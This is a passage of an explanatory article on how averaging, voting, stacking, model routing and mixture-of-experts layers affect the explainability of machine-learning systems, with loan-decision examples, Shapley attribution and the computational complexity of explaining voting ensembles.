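# Do Ensembles and Expert Routing Make AI Systems Harder to Explain and Oversee?

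## Ways of combining models, and what explaining them requires

Many machine-learning systems combine several models. A fraud detector may average the scores of five hundred decision trees, and a chatbot may send each word of a question through a different handful of subnetworks. Engineers do this because combined predictions are usually more accurate, or because a large system needs less computation when most of it stays idle. Combining models also changes what people can find out about how the system produced an output. A bank that refuses a loan may have to give a reason, and a researcher who finds unsafe behaviour in a language model wants to know which part of it to examine.

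The best-known combined system is the ensemble, which computes one output from the outputs of several models, called its members. The members are trained separately or added one after another. The function that merges their outputs, such as an average or a vote, is called the combining rule. Other systems combine parts inside a single neural network, or keep several whole models and run one of them per request.

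### One loan application, four systems

Suppose a bank lends when the estimated probability of repayment is at least 0.75. Its three models output 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for one applicant.

If the bank averages the three models' outputs, it gets 0.7 and refuses the loan. If each model votes yes or no at the same threshold, the applicant gets the loan by two votes to one. The models and the application are the same in both cases, so any explanation of the refusal has to mention the combining rule.

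The bank could instead train a fourth model on the outputs of the other three, using old loans whose outcomes it knows. This method is called stacking, and the fourth model is called the second-level model. If the model that gave 0.4 was right about most of the old loans on which it differed from the other two, the second-level model might output 0.5 for this applicant.

The bank could instead give the whole application, as text, to a language model with mixture-of-experts layers. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through many layers in sequence. A mixture-of-experts layer has many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small learned function, called the router, which scores the experts for each token and selects a few. Despite the name, an expert need not correspond to a human speciality, and no expert outputs a decision about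 the loan. Each selected expert adds a list of numbers to a running total, which later layers then process.

Finally, the bank could buy the decision from a service that holds several complete models. A model router, a component outside the networks, chooses which model answers each request. It might send a routine application to a small, cheap model and a complicated one to a large model. Only one model computes each applicant's answer, but two applicants with nearly the same figures may be sent to different models.

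### Origins, and use in 2026

The mixture of experts goes back to the early 1990s. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained a system of separate networks, each of which learned to handle a subset of the training cases. On a vowel discrimination task, their procedure divided the work into subtasks that very simple networks could solve. Their mixture was the whole model, whereas Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, used a mixture of up to thousands of experts as a layer inside a larger language network. A router, trained jointly with the experts, selected which ones to use at each position in the text. The purpose was to increase capacity, so that a network could hold up to 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) but use only a small part of them on any one token.

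Stacking dates from 1992, when Wolpert's *Stacked Generalization* described how to train one model on the guesses of other models, its members. Members look more accurate than they are on examples they have already seen, so Wolpert proposed holding out one example, training the members on the rest, recording their guesses for the held-out example, and repeating this for every example. With five examples and two members, the second-level model learns from five rows, each with two guesses and the right answer. The members then train again on all five examples before the system takes new questions. Wolpert conceded that choosing the members and the second-level model was, for the time being, "black art".

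Breiman (1996) introduced bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, in *Bagging Predictors*. He drew random samples with replacement from one training set, grew a decision tree on each, and let the trees vote on a category or averaged their predictions of a number. Each sample leaves out about 37 per cent of the cases, so the trees differ. On seven data sets, 50 trees voting together made 6 to 43 per cent fewer errors than a single tree. Breiman acknowledged that "what one loses, with the trees, is a simple and interpretable structure." *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) added a random choice of features at each split of each tree, and called the resulting forest "impenetrable" to simple interpretation.

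Boosting adds members one after another. AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in the mid-1990s, raises the weight of the training examples that the latest member got wrong, so that the next member concentrates on them. *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (Dietterich, 1999) groups it with bagging because both produce variety by altering the training data. But a bagged tree is a complete attempt at the task, while a late member of a boosted ensemble is closer to a correction of earlier members and makes little sense alone. It may even be fitted to errors in the data. When Breiman made 5 per cent of the labels in a breast cancer data set wrong, AdaBoost's error rate rose by 43.2 per cent and that of one type of random forest by 1.8 per cent, because AdaBoost kept increasing the weight of the mislabelled cases.

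Mixtures of experts are the type of combination whose prevalence in 2026 is easiest to establish. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls them the dominant choice for scaling large language models. According to *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, from the newsletter ByteByteGo, every major frontier model with downloadable weights from 2025 and 2026 is a mixture of experts. These models can now have hundreds of experts. In Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the router selects 16 of 896 experts for each token, under 2 per cent, and two further experts process every token, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), an engineering paper on running the model.

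Developers still release dense networks, which use all their parameters on every token. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 family, for example, includes both dense and mixture-of-experts models. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of downloads among the open language models they track. They do not split that count by architecture, so although mixtures dominate among the largest models, they may not dominate among the models people download most.

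The evidence for the other methods is looser. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) describes random forests and XGBoost, a boosting program, as widely used. Bagging and boosting typically combine models of one type, and *Generating ensembles of heterogeneous classifiers using Stacked Generalization* (Sesmero, Ledezma and Sanchis, 2015) reports that stacking has become a common way to combine models of different types. The investor Tunguz writes in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that developers on the OpenRouter marketplace send each request to the best available model. This is weak evidence about automatic routing between whole models, since some of those developers may be choosing by hand.

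### Three questions about one output

The refused applicant, or an auditor acting for them, can ask which input features, such as income, existing debts or the length of the credit record, drove the output. An answer that divides the output among the input features is called a feature attribution.

They can also ask which member was most responsible for it. This looks easy at the bank that averages its models' outputs, because the model that output 0.4 pulled the result below the threshold. A member attribution divides an output among the models or experts that produced it. For a mixture-of-experts network, this attribution can become very long. If an application of 500 tokens passes through 50 layers that each select 16 experts per token, the network uses an expert 400,000 times in making the decision.

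A finding about each member may not hold for the whole system. Suppose an auditor has checked two loan-scoring models and found that a higher income never lowers the score in either. Their average also has this property, because the sum of two functions that never fall also never falls. A model router can break it. For example, the router might send incomes below 40,000 to a model that outputs 0.8 just under that line, and incomes above 40,000 to one that outputs 0.7 just over it. An applicant whose pay rises slightly past 40,000 would then get a lower score and could lose the loan, although both models passed the check.

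### Dividing the credit

Attribution is hard because contributors overlap, so the value of one depends on which others are present. Breiman measured the importance of each variable in a forest by scrambling its values and counting the extra errors. In a diabetes data set, variable 2 ranked first and variable 8 second. Yet a forest that used variable 2 alone had an error rate of 29.7 per cent, and adding variable 8 lowered it only to 29.4 per cent, because the two variables carry some of the same information.

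The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, deals with this by crediting each contributor with its average added effect over all orders in which contributors could join. For contributor $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ contributors,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $S$ is any group that does not include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only that group is present. The term in brackets is what $i$ adds to the output by joining the group. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

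With two contributors, the fraction is always one half. Suppose a model outputs 0.5 when it has no information about an applicant, 0.7 given only the income, 0.6 given only the repayment history, and 0.9 given both. Income raises the output by 0.2 if it is added first and by 0.3 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. Repayment history raises it by 0.1 or 0.2, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.4, the difference between 0.5 and 0.9.

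The contributors can also be members of an ensemble, but then someone has to decide how to treat an absent member. Suppose two models output 0.9 and 0.5, the ensemble averages them to 0.7, and the starting value with neither model present is 0.5. If an absent model is left out of the average, the Shapley values are 0.3 for the first model and −0.1 for the second. If an absent model's output is replaced with the starting value of 0.5, they are 0.2 and 0. Whether the second model lowered the score or had no effect on it therefore depends on how absent models are treated, which the Shapley formula does not specify.

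For input features, the same choice is which group to compare against. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, explained a model's mortality prediction for an older man. When he was compared with the general population, age and sex received much of the credit. When he was compared with other older men, the effect of sex disappeared, age counted for less, and physical activity counted for much more. Both attributions are correct because each explains how his prediction differs from those for a different group.

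A faithful explanation matches what the system computed. A refusal letter that gives low income as the reason is unfaithful if the score depended on the applicant's postcode instead, however reasonable the letter sounds. In a mixture-of-experts network, the router's selections are easy to record, but they may not faithfully explain the output. Herbst and colleagues point out that selection only gives an expert the opportunity to process a token. The expert may then output something close to zero, so a list of selected experts can include some that contributed almost nothing.

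### Concepts inside a neural network

Knowing which expert contributed is not enough to know what it computed. An expert contains many neurons, each of which outputs one number per token. Researchers can study a neuron by looking for the inputs that make it respond strongly, but these inputs are often unrelated. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic, as opposed to a monosemantic neuron, which responds to only one.

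The standard explanation for this is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting concepts share them. For example, the outputs of two neurons define a point on a plane, and three concepts can each take a direction on that plane, 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). As long as only one concept is present at a time, the rest of the network can identify it from the two outputs. But the first neuron takes part in all three concepts and the second in two of them, so neither neuron represents a single concept. The directions interfere with each other a good deal on a plane, but with thousands of neurons there is room for far more directions than neurons, nearly at right angles to one another, and the interference can be small.

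A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network for undoing this. Researchers train it to represent a model's internal activity as a few active features from a long list, and then to reconstruct the original activity from those features. In the toy example, it would ideally recover three features from the two neurons. People can name many of the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models. But the method needs a lot of data and computing power for every layer, and Herbst and colleagues cite several studies of its other limitations.

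### Hard to read, hard to compute, out of reach

"Hard to explain" can mean that a person cannot follow the explanation, or that a computer cannot produce it in reasonable time. Bassan and colleagues study the computational meaning, in which a model counts as interpretable if an algorithm can generate explanations of its decisions efficiently. Shapley values show how much computation an explanation can require. With 30 features, calculating them directly needs the model's output for each of over a billion groups of features. A model can be easy to explain in one sense and hard in the other. A linear model is a weighted sum of its inputs, and two of them may be short enough to read at a glance, yet exact explanations of a vote between them are already computationally intractable in general. Conversely, a computer may produce a list of ten thousand attributions in a second, but the list would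 be useless to a loan officer.

Sometimes the people explaining a combined system cannot access all of its models. A bank's loan model, for example, may take a credit score as an input, and that score is often the output of another company's model. Chen and colleagues note that general-purpose attribution methods need access to every model in the series, but institutions cannot share these models because they are proprietary. This matters because such scores exist for nearly every American consumer and can hide discrimination.

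Some people who work on combined systems expect more parts to mean more to explain. Chen and colleagues hold that a series of models is inherently harder to explain than a single model, and Breiman's remarks about bagged trees and forests suggest a similar view. Others expect separate parts to give reviewers more places to look. A reviewer can see from the bank's three scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 that the members' outputs differ, which a single model's 0.7 would not show. Another argument, for mixtures of experts, is based on superposition. If each expert processes only some of the tokens, its neurons may have fewer concepts to represent, and its role may be narrow enough to describe in a sentence.

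## Averaging and voting

Averaging and voting are the simplest ways to combine models because neither has to be trained. Even when applied to the same models, they can differ in how easy the result is to explain. An average of a thousand readable models can be as readable as any one of them, while a vote between only two can be hard to explain.

Suppose a bank measures income and debt in units above or below its average applicant, and has two scoring models:

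$$f_1 = 3\cdot\text{income} - \text{debt}, \qquad f_2 = \text{income} - 3\cdot\text{debt}$$

Their average is 2·income − 2·debt. Anyone who can read one of the two models can read this, and an average of a thousand such models would still have one weight for income and one for debt.

Now suppose the bank approves a loan only if both scores are positive. An applicant with income 2 and debt 1 scores 5 on $f_1$ and −1 on $f_2$, so the bank refuses, although it would approve if it used the average score of 2. An applicant with income −1 and debt −2 scores −1 and 5, so the bank refuses again. An applicant halfway between these two, with income 0.5 and debt −0.5, scores 2 on both models and gets the loan. No single set of weights can produce these three decisions. A weighted sum always gives the halfway applicant a score halfway between the other two, so if both of those are below the cut-off,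 the halfway score is too.

### Attributions that add up

Most ensembles contain trees, which have no weights to average. The linearity of Shapley values, however, applies to members of any kind. *Explainable Adaptive Tree-based Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) states that the Shapley value of a linear combination is the same linear combination of the individual Shapley values.

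The derivation is short. Let the ensemble's output be $F(x) = \sum_m w_m f_m(x)$, where $w_m$ is the weight of member $m$. The Shapley formula needs $v(S)$, the output when only the features in $S$ are known, and this is usually an average over possible values of the other features. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so for every group $S$

$$v_F(S) = \sum_m w_m\, v_m(S)$$

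The Shapley formula then only subtracts such values, multiplies the differences by fixed fractions and adds them up. All these steps keep the members' terms apart, which gives

$$\phi_i(F) = \sum_m w_m\, \phi_i(f_m)$$

Any weighted average therefore has an exact table of features by members. The table below is for the applicant with income 2 and debt 1, with each unknown feature set to zero, the average applicant's value. Each model has a weight of one half.

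| | From $f_1$ | From $f_2$ | Averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Debt | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Total | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

The right-hand column is the feature attribution and the bottom row is a member attribution. The table also shows where the members disagree, since $f_2$ pulled the score down because of the debt. A single model with weights of 2 and −2 would give the same right-hand column, but no breakdown by member. Every member must treat unknown features the same way. If one vendor's model compares the applicant with all adults and another's with previous borrowers, the totals still add up, but they mix comparisons against different groups.

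The averaging in the table can fail once a threshold turns scores into votes. Each model now votes 1 to approve an applicant if its score is positive, and 0 to refuse otherwise. The average applicant scores zero on both models, so the baseline is 0 for both votes and for the joint decision. For the applicant with income 2 and debt 1, $f_1$ votes 1, with Shapley values of 1 for income and 0 for debt. $f_2$ votes 0, with 0.5 for income and −0.5 for debt. Averaging these gives 0.75 and −0.25, a total of 0.5. But a bank that requires both votes outputs 0, and the correct Shapley values for its decision are 0.5 and −0.5. The derivation fails at its first step, because the joint decision for a group of known features is no longer a fixed weighted sum of the members' votes for that group.

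A milder version of this affects probabilities. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, give an example of a boosted ensemble in which two trees output −3 and −2. The program adds these to get −5, classifies by the sign, and converts the sum into a probability of 0.0067 with an S-shaped function. The −5 can be attributed exactly, as the sum of the two trees' outputs. But the tree that outputs −2 lowers the probability by 0.38 if it is added first and by 0.04 if it is added second. Shapley values can average over the two orders, but they can't be obtained by adding up separate explanations of the two trees.

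### Why sums of trees are fast to explain

Linearity also saves computation. TreeSHAP, an algorithm for computing the Shapley values of tree ensembles, explains each tree separately and adds the results. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) gives its running time as proportional to $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves in a tree and $D$ the greatest depth. For 500 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, this takes on the order of a million steps. Computing the values directly for 30 features would require running all 500 trees for each of about a billion groups of features.

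Within one tree, TreeSHAP saves time by sharing work between groups of known features. For a single group, the algorithm could walk down the tree, following the applicant's own branch at each test of a known feature. At a test of an unknown feature, it would follow both branches, weighted by the share of training cases that went each way. TreeSHAP in effect does this for all groups in a single pass by recording what proportion of groups reach each leaf. It keeps separate records for groups of different sizes because the fraction in the Shapley formula depends on size. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later reduced the factor $D^2$ to $D$, and noted that all the algorithms then in use for ensembles still handled each tree individually. Doubling the number of trees therefore only doubles the work.

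Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, compared TreeSHAP, whose values have no sampling error, with methods that treat the model as a black box and sample its outputs. They estimated that, for a chronic kidney disease data set with 333 features and 3,939 patients, sampling would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce reasonably stable Shapley values, and over three years for the version that also credits pairs of features.

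They also examined an older shortcut, which follows the applicant's path down each tree and credits every change in the expected output to the feature tested at that point. In a single tree this is biased, because it reflects only the order in which that tree tests the features. Adding trees improves the explanation by bringing the shortcut's results closer to the Shapley values, and for an infinite ensemble of random, fully grown trees on yes/no features, the results converge to those values.

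TreeSHAP's attributions are exact only for a given method of filling in unknown features. The method can use either the training cases that went down each branch or values from a separate reference set. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that these two options give different attributions whenever features are correlated, as they nearly always are in lending. A single tree has the same ambiguity, so combining trees does not cause it.

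### Boosted models that people can read

Attributing one applicant's output exactly to the features doesn't make the whole model readable, because a sum of 500 deep trees has no short description. To make the model readable, the designer has to restrict what the trees may contain.

Explainable boosting machines do this by allowing each small tree to test only one feature. All the trees that test income then add up to a single curve for income, and likewise for every other feature:

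$$F(x) = c + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_n(x_n)$$

Suppose three of the trees test income. One adds 0.2 above 30,000, another adds 0.3 above 50,000, and a third subtracts 0.1 above 90,000. Added together, they give an income curve that is at 0 up to 30,000, 0.2 from there to 50,000, 0.5 from there to 90,000, and 0.4 above that. A model with 5,000 such trees and 12 features can be drawn as 12 graphs, and training it for longer changes their shapes but not their number. Bagging also leaves one graph per feature, since the average of several income curves is another income curve. If unknown features take values from a reference set, a feature's Shapley value is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height over that set.

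Because of this restriction, separate curves for income and debt cannot show that a low income matters only for applicants with large debts. Explainable boosting machines can include selected pairs of features, which people can view as heat maps. They still leave out interactions among three or more features, and a model with 300 features would still have 300 graphs to read.

The smallest model is not always the most informative either. Lundberg and colleagues simulated health outcomes that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the effect of body mass index more curved, a linear model gave more weight to features that had no effect on the outcome. Its weights were easy to read and described the linear model correctly, but they were a poor guide to the data.

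### What voting costs

Bassan and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on votes. They worked out how hard it is to compute five types of explanation, for single models and for ensembles that use majority or weighted voting:

- Checking a sufficient reason means deciding whether a given set of features guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take.
- Finding a minimum sufficient reason means finding the smallest such set.
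- The minimum change is the smallest number of features that someone would have to alter to flip the decision.
- Counting completions means fixing some features and computing what share of all possible values for the rest leaves the decision unchanged.
- Shapley values are as defined above, but for the yes/no decision.

Their results use the standard classes of complexity theory. A problem is polynomial if an algorithm can solve it in time that grows at most as a fixed power of the input size, which theorists count as efficient. NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have no known polynomial algorithm, and most researchers believe none exists. Problems in the class $\Sigma_2^P$ can be even harder, because checking each guess at a solution may be coNP-hard. #P problems require counting solutions, and theorists generally believe the hardest of these are harder than any problem in the other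 classes here.

| Explanation | One tree | Vote of trees | One linear model | Vote of linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Minimum change | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | polynomial | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Count completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
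| Shapley values | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

For trees, voting makes all five explanations harder. For linear models, it makes three of them harder, and the other two are already hard for a single model that outputs yes or no. If the weights are small whole numbers, however, those two become easy for a single linear model but stay hard for a vote.

A construction in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021), which Bassan and colleagues extend to other kinds of member, shows where the difficulty comes from. For example, a forest might have three small trees that each vote to refuse an applicant under a different condition, such as a low income combined with no savings, and two trees that always vote to refuse. Refusal needs three of the five votes, so the forest refuses whenever at least one of the conditions holds. With $n$ conditions and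 $n-1$ constant trees, a majority vote can represent any list of conditions joined by "or". Checking whether a low income guarantees refusal then requires checking whether the conditions together cover every possible applicant with a low income, which is a classic hard problem even if each condition involves only three features. Shrinking the members therefore does not help, and Bassan and colleagues found all five explanations intractable for ensembles whose members have a constant size.

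Reducing the number of members helps in some cases but does little for linear models. With only two of them, checking a sufficient reason and finding the minimum change are already hard. The proof uses subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some numbers in a given set add up to exactly $T$. One linear model can output yes for totals above $T$ and another for totals below $T$, so both output no only if the total is exactly $T$. Finding the minimum sufficient reason reaches its full difficulty with five linear models. These results matter less for a scorecard with weights like 3 and 12, because subset-sum is hard only for numbers with many digits. For small whole numbers, a computer can tabulate every possible total.

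With $k$ trees of $m$ leaves each, by contrast, an applicant lands in one of at most $m^k$ combinations of leaves, and a program can check these one at a time. Three trees with 50 leaves each have 125,000 combinations. For any fixed number of trees, four of the five explanations therefore take polynomial time. Finding a sufficient reason with no redundant features also takes polynomial time, though finding the smallest one is hard even in a single tree. For this reason, Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. Under a vote, the work grows exponentially with the number of trees, whereas each extra tree adds only a little work under a sum. A forest of 100 trees with 50 leaves each has around $10^{170}$ combinations, and Izza and Marques-Silva got their best accuracy with 100 trees when they tried forests of between 30 and 200.

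For neural networks, explaining an ensemble falls in the same complexity class as explaining a single network, because a program can rewrite the ensemble as one larger network in polynomial time. But all five explanations are already hard to compute for a single network.

It follows from the table that the way a bank combines two linear models can affect how hard the result is to explain. If the bank averages their scores and then applies a cut-off, the result is a single linear model with a cut-off, so checking a sufficient reason or finding the minimum change is fast. If it applies the cut-off to each of the same two models and then counts votes, both tasks can become intractable.

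### How TreeSHAP can be fast if Shapley values are hard

TreeSHAP quickly computes exact Shapley values for large tree ensembles, which seems to contradict the last row of the table. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, resolve this by distinguishing ensembles that output a number from those that output a class. Shapley values for a numerical output take polynomial time to compute if unknown features take their values from a reference case or a reference data set. Computing them for a class output is intractable even in the simplest setting, which uses a single reference case.

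An identity in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) helps to explain the difference. For a model $M$ with $n$ yes/no features and output 0 or 1, if every combination of features is equally likely, the Shapley values for an input $e$ satisfy

$$\sum_i \phi_i = M(e) - \frac{\text{number of inputs that } M \text{ accepts}}{2^n}$$

Suppose a model with three features accepts an applicant, and the Shapley values sum to 0.25. Then the model accepts six of the eight possible inputs. A fast way to compute the Shapley values would therefore give a fast way to count accepted inputs. For a sum of trees, the corresponding quantity is the average output, which is easy to compute by adding the trees' average outputs. But counting the inputs on which the sum clears a threshold requires considering all the trees together.

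Marzouk and colleagues show that in a voting forest, it can be intractable even to find out whether a feature gets any credit for the output. They take a set of conditions and build one tree for each, which votes yes only if that condition holds and an extra feature is on. They then add trees that always vote no, one fewer than the number of conditions, so a yes majority requires every condition to hold and the extra feature to be on. The extra feature has a Shapley value above zero exactly when some input satisfies all the conditions, and deciding whether such an input exists is NP-hard.

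The term "soft voting" adds to the confusion because papers define it differently. Marzouk and colleagues conclude that "soft-voting" ensembles, by which they mean ensembles whose final output is a number, are easier to explain than "hard-voting" ones. Bassan and colleagues extend their hardness results to soft voting, but in their definition the averaged probabilities still pass through a threshold at the end. Both results are correct, but they apply to different kinds of ensemble. The forests in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, average probability estimates instead of counting votes, so Izza and Marques-Silva had to modify the library to get the majority vote that Breiman described.

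In practice, TreeSHAP explains the score but not the decision. This is the right explanation for a lender who sets interest rates by score. A refused applicant learns how much each feature raised or lowered the score, but not which features would have been enough by themselves for a refusal.

### Solvers in practice

All these hardness results concern the worst case, and the proofs use artificial forests, such as one in which nearly half the trees ignore the input. Real forests might be much easier to explain, and for one kind of explanation there is good evidence that they are.

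Izza and Marques-Silva computed sufficient reasons with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula. The basic procedure starts with all of a person's features fixed and frees them one at a time. Each time, the solver searches for values of the free features that would change the forest's output. If there are none, the feature stays free. Otherwise it is fixed again. After one pass, the features still fixed are enough to guarantee the output, and none of them is redundant. In their small example, two of three trees vote that a patient has heart disease. The explanation keeps blocked arteries and chest pain, which guarantee the forest's output whatever the patient's weight and circulation.

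They tested this on 32 data sets with 100 trees per forest, up to 64 features and tree depths of 3 to 8. On a laptop, the average time per explanation was under a second for all but three data sets. On one data set with 64 features and 10 classes, the average was 2.78 seconds and the slowest case took 14.64 seconds. Anchor, a popular method that offers no formal guarantee, was slower on more than 96 per cent of cases. So a task that is intractable in theory can take a fraction of a second on forests of a common size.

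This success is limited, however. The solver finds a sufficient reason with no redundant features, which is easier than finding the smallest one, and it does not count completions or compute Shapley values for the vote. It also returns only one reason when there may be several. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) discusses a patient whom a model classes as susceptible to a disease. Her age and blood type together guarantee that result, and so do her age and weight. A doctor who saw only one of these reasons might draw the wrong conclusion about her weight. Ji and Darwiche translate the whole forest into logical circuits, from which they can list every reason and every shortest way to flip the decision. This takes more computation, and they acknowledge that solver-based methods still handle the largest numbers of trees.

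*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) proposes a weaker kind of reason, the "majoritary reason", which is a set of features that guarantees the votes of some fixed majority of the trees. A program can check the trees one at a time, so finding such a set takes polynomial time. The set may include irrelevant features, because it has to guarantee the votes of the same majority even though different majorities could produce the same result. In the experiments, though, majoritary reasons were usually slightly shorter than sufficient reasons.

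Chagas and colleagues point out another weakness of sufficient reasons for boosted trees, which is that they guarantee the class but not the confidence. An explanation for an applicant the model rejects with 95 per cent confidence may also cover applicants it rejects with 51 per cent. When they added a minimum confidence to the search, the explanations became only modestly longer.

### When the majority's reasons contradict its decision

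Some problems with explaining a vote would remain even with faster solvers. Suppose each of three members denies a loan only if the applicant has a low income and a bad credit history. The members' outputs for one applicant are as follows.

| | Income low? | History bad? | Deny? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

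Most members class the income as low, and most class the history as bad. Under the rule every member follows, the applicant should then not get the loan, yet most members vote to approve it.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, with three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both a valid contract and a breach. If the judges vote on liability directly, the defendant is not liable. If they vote on the two premises and apply the law to the results, the defendant is liable. In another example, a majority of workers accepts each of three premises for giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure, but every worker rejects the conclusion.

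The problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, describe the paradox as an instance of a general theorem they had proved two years earlier: no procedure meeting certain minimal conditions can always turn consistent individual judgments into consistent collective ones. A group can avoid the paradox by voting only on the premises, or by overruling the majority on one of the issues. For an ensemble, either change creates a different system, which may approve different people.

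The same thing can happen to whole patterns of decisions. *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (2012) treats a set of classifiers as a group of judges. In one of its examples, linear classifiers can label four points in every pattern except 0110 and 1001. But if three linear classifiers output 0100, 0010 and 1110, the majority outputs 0110. Each classifier has a simple set of weights, but no single linear model can reproduce their majority vote.

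The reverse of the case in the table is awkward for someone who has to write to applicants. Suppose each member approves a loan only if it classes the income as sufficient and the history as good. One member classes both favourably, another faults only the history, and the third faults only the income. The bank refuses the loan by two votes to one, although a majority classes the income as sufficient and a majority classes the history as good. Most members do not share a reason for the refusal, so the bank could not find "the ensemble's reason" by tallying the members' reasons. A faithful letter could say that one model voted against the loan because of the income, another voted against it because of the history, and two votes are enough for a refusal.

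Averaging scores avoids the problem if each member's score is a sum of separate contributions from income and history, because the averaged contributions then add up to the averaged score, as in the table of features by members. Averaging does not help if the members combine the reasons in some other way. For example, if the members that deny loans only for both low income and bad history output 1 for yes and 0 for no, the average for each reason is 2/3. Multiplying those two averages gives 4/9, but the average for denial is 1/3.

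Reasons in terms of the original inputs are also safe. Those members may differ only because their cut-offs differ. Suppose the applicant earns 38,000 and has a history score of 610. Members 1 and 2 class an income below 40,000 as low, and member 3 uses a cut-off of 35,000. Members 1 and 3 class a history score below 620 as bad, and member 2 uses a cut-off of 600. The bank can truthfully state that an income of 38,000 and a history score of at least 600 guarantee approval, because members 2 and 3 will both vote for the loan.

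## Stacking: explaining a model that takes other models as input

An average or a vote combines the members' outputs by a rule that someone chose in advance, whereas in a stack a second-level model learns the rule from data. That model can be as complicated as any of the members. A bank that wants to explain a stack's decision therefore has to explain how each member scored the applicant and what the second-level model did with the scores.

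### Training on predictions for unseen cases

A bank with 10,000 old loans could build a stack as follows:

1. It splits the loans into five groups of 2,000, called folds.
2. It trains each member on four folds and records the member's scores for the fifth. It repeats this until every fold has been the one left out.
3. It trains the second-level model on a table of these scores, which has a row for each loan, a column for each member, and a final column for whether the borrower repaid.
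4. It trains each member again on all 10,000 loans. These final members score new applicants, and the second-level model combines their scores.

The scores from step 2 are out-of-fold predictions, because each comes from a version of the member that wasn't trained on the loan it scores. Ting and Witten used ten folds in *Issues in Stacked Generalization* (1999). Leaving out one loan at a time, as Wolpert proposed, would mean training every member 10,000 times.

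Suppose one member is a nearest-neighbour model, which copies the outcome of the most similar old loan. For a loan in its own training data, the most similar loan is that loan itself, so the member is always right. A second-level model trained on such scores would learn to follow this member and ignore the others, even though it may be mediocre on new cases. On the artificial Waveform data set, Ting and Witten's nearest-neighbour model got 26.2 per cent of new cases wrong, against 17.1 per cent for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic model. Because Ting and Witten trained their second-level model on out-of-fold predictions, it gave naive Bayes the largest weight for all three categories.

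Without this precaution, an explanation could faithfully show that a decision depended almost entirely on the nearest-neighbour model. The fault would lie in the stack, for relying on a model that only looked accurate.

### Credit to members and credit to features

A member attribution for a stack treats the second-level model as an ordinary model whose inputs are the member models' scores. A feature attribution has to trace the output back through the member models to the original inputs, such as income and debt, and the two attributions can conflict.

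Chen and colleagues trained five neural networks to predict mortality and combined them in three ways. Averaging beat each individual network, logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) beat averaging, and boosted trees beat both. The logistic regression relied mainly on the two most accurate networks. But in the boosted-tree stack, a high risk estimate from one of those two networks lowered the final estimate. An auditor who explained only that network would correctly find the features that raised its estimate, but might wrongly conclude that they also raised the stack's.

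If the second-level model is linear, the stack's output is a weighted sum of its members' outputs, which makes it easy to credit the original features. Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's credit in the stack is exactly the weighted sum of its credits in the members, with negative weights reversing the sign. With logistic regression, this works for the weighted sum but not for the probability computed from it. If the second-level model is a boosted tree model or a neural network, another method is needed.

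### Passing credit back through the stack

In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019), Chen, Lundberg and Lee adapted a technique for passing credit back through the layers of a neural network so that it also works for stacks that mix networks, trees and linear models. They called the method DeepSHAP and published a version named G-DeepSHAP in 2022.

The method compares an applicant $x$ with a reference case $b$. It first explains the second-level model, which gives each member $m$ a credit $\Phi_m$ for its part in changing the final output. It then explains each member separately, which gives feature $j$ a credit $\phi_j(f_m)$ for its part in changing that member's score. Finally, it divides each member's credit among the features in proportion to their shares of the change in the score:

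$$\phi_j \approx \sum_m \Phi_m \, \frac{\phi_j(f_m)}{f_m(x) - f_m(b)}$$

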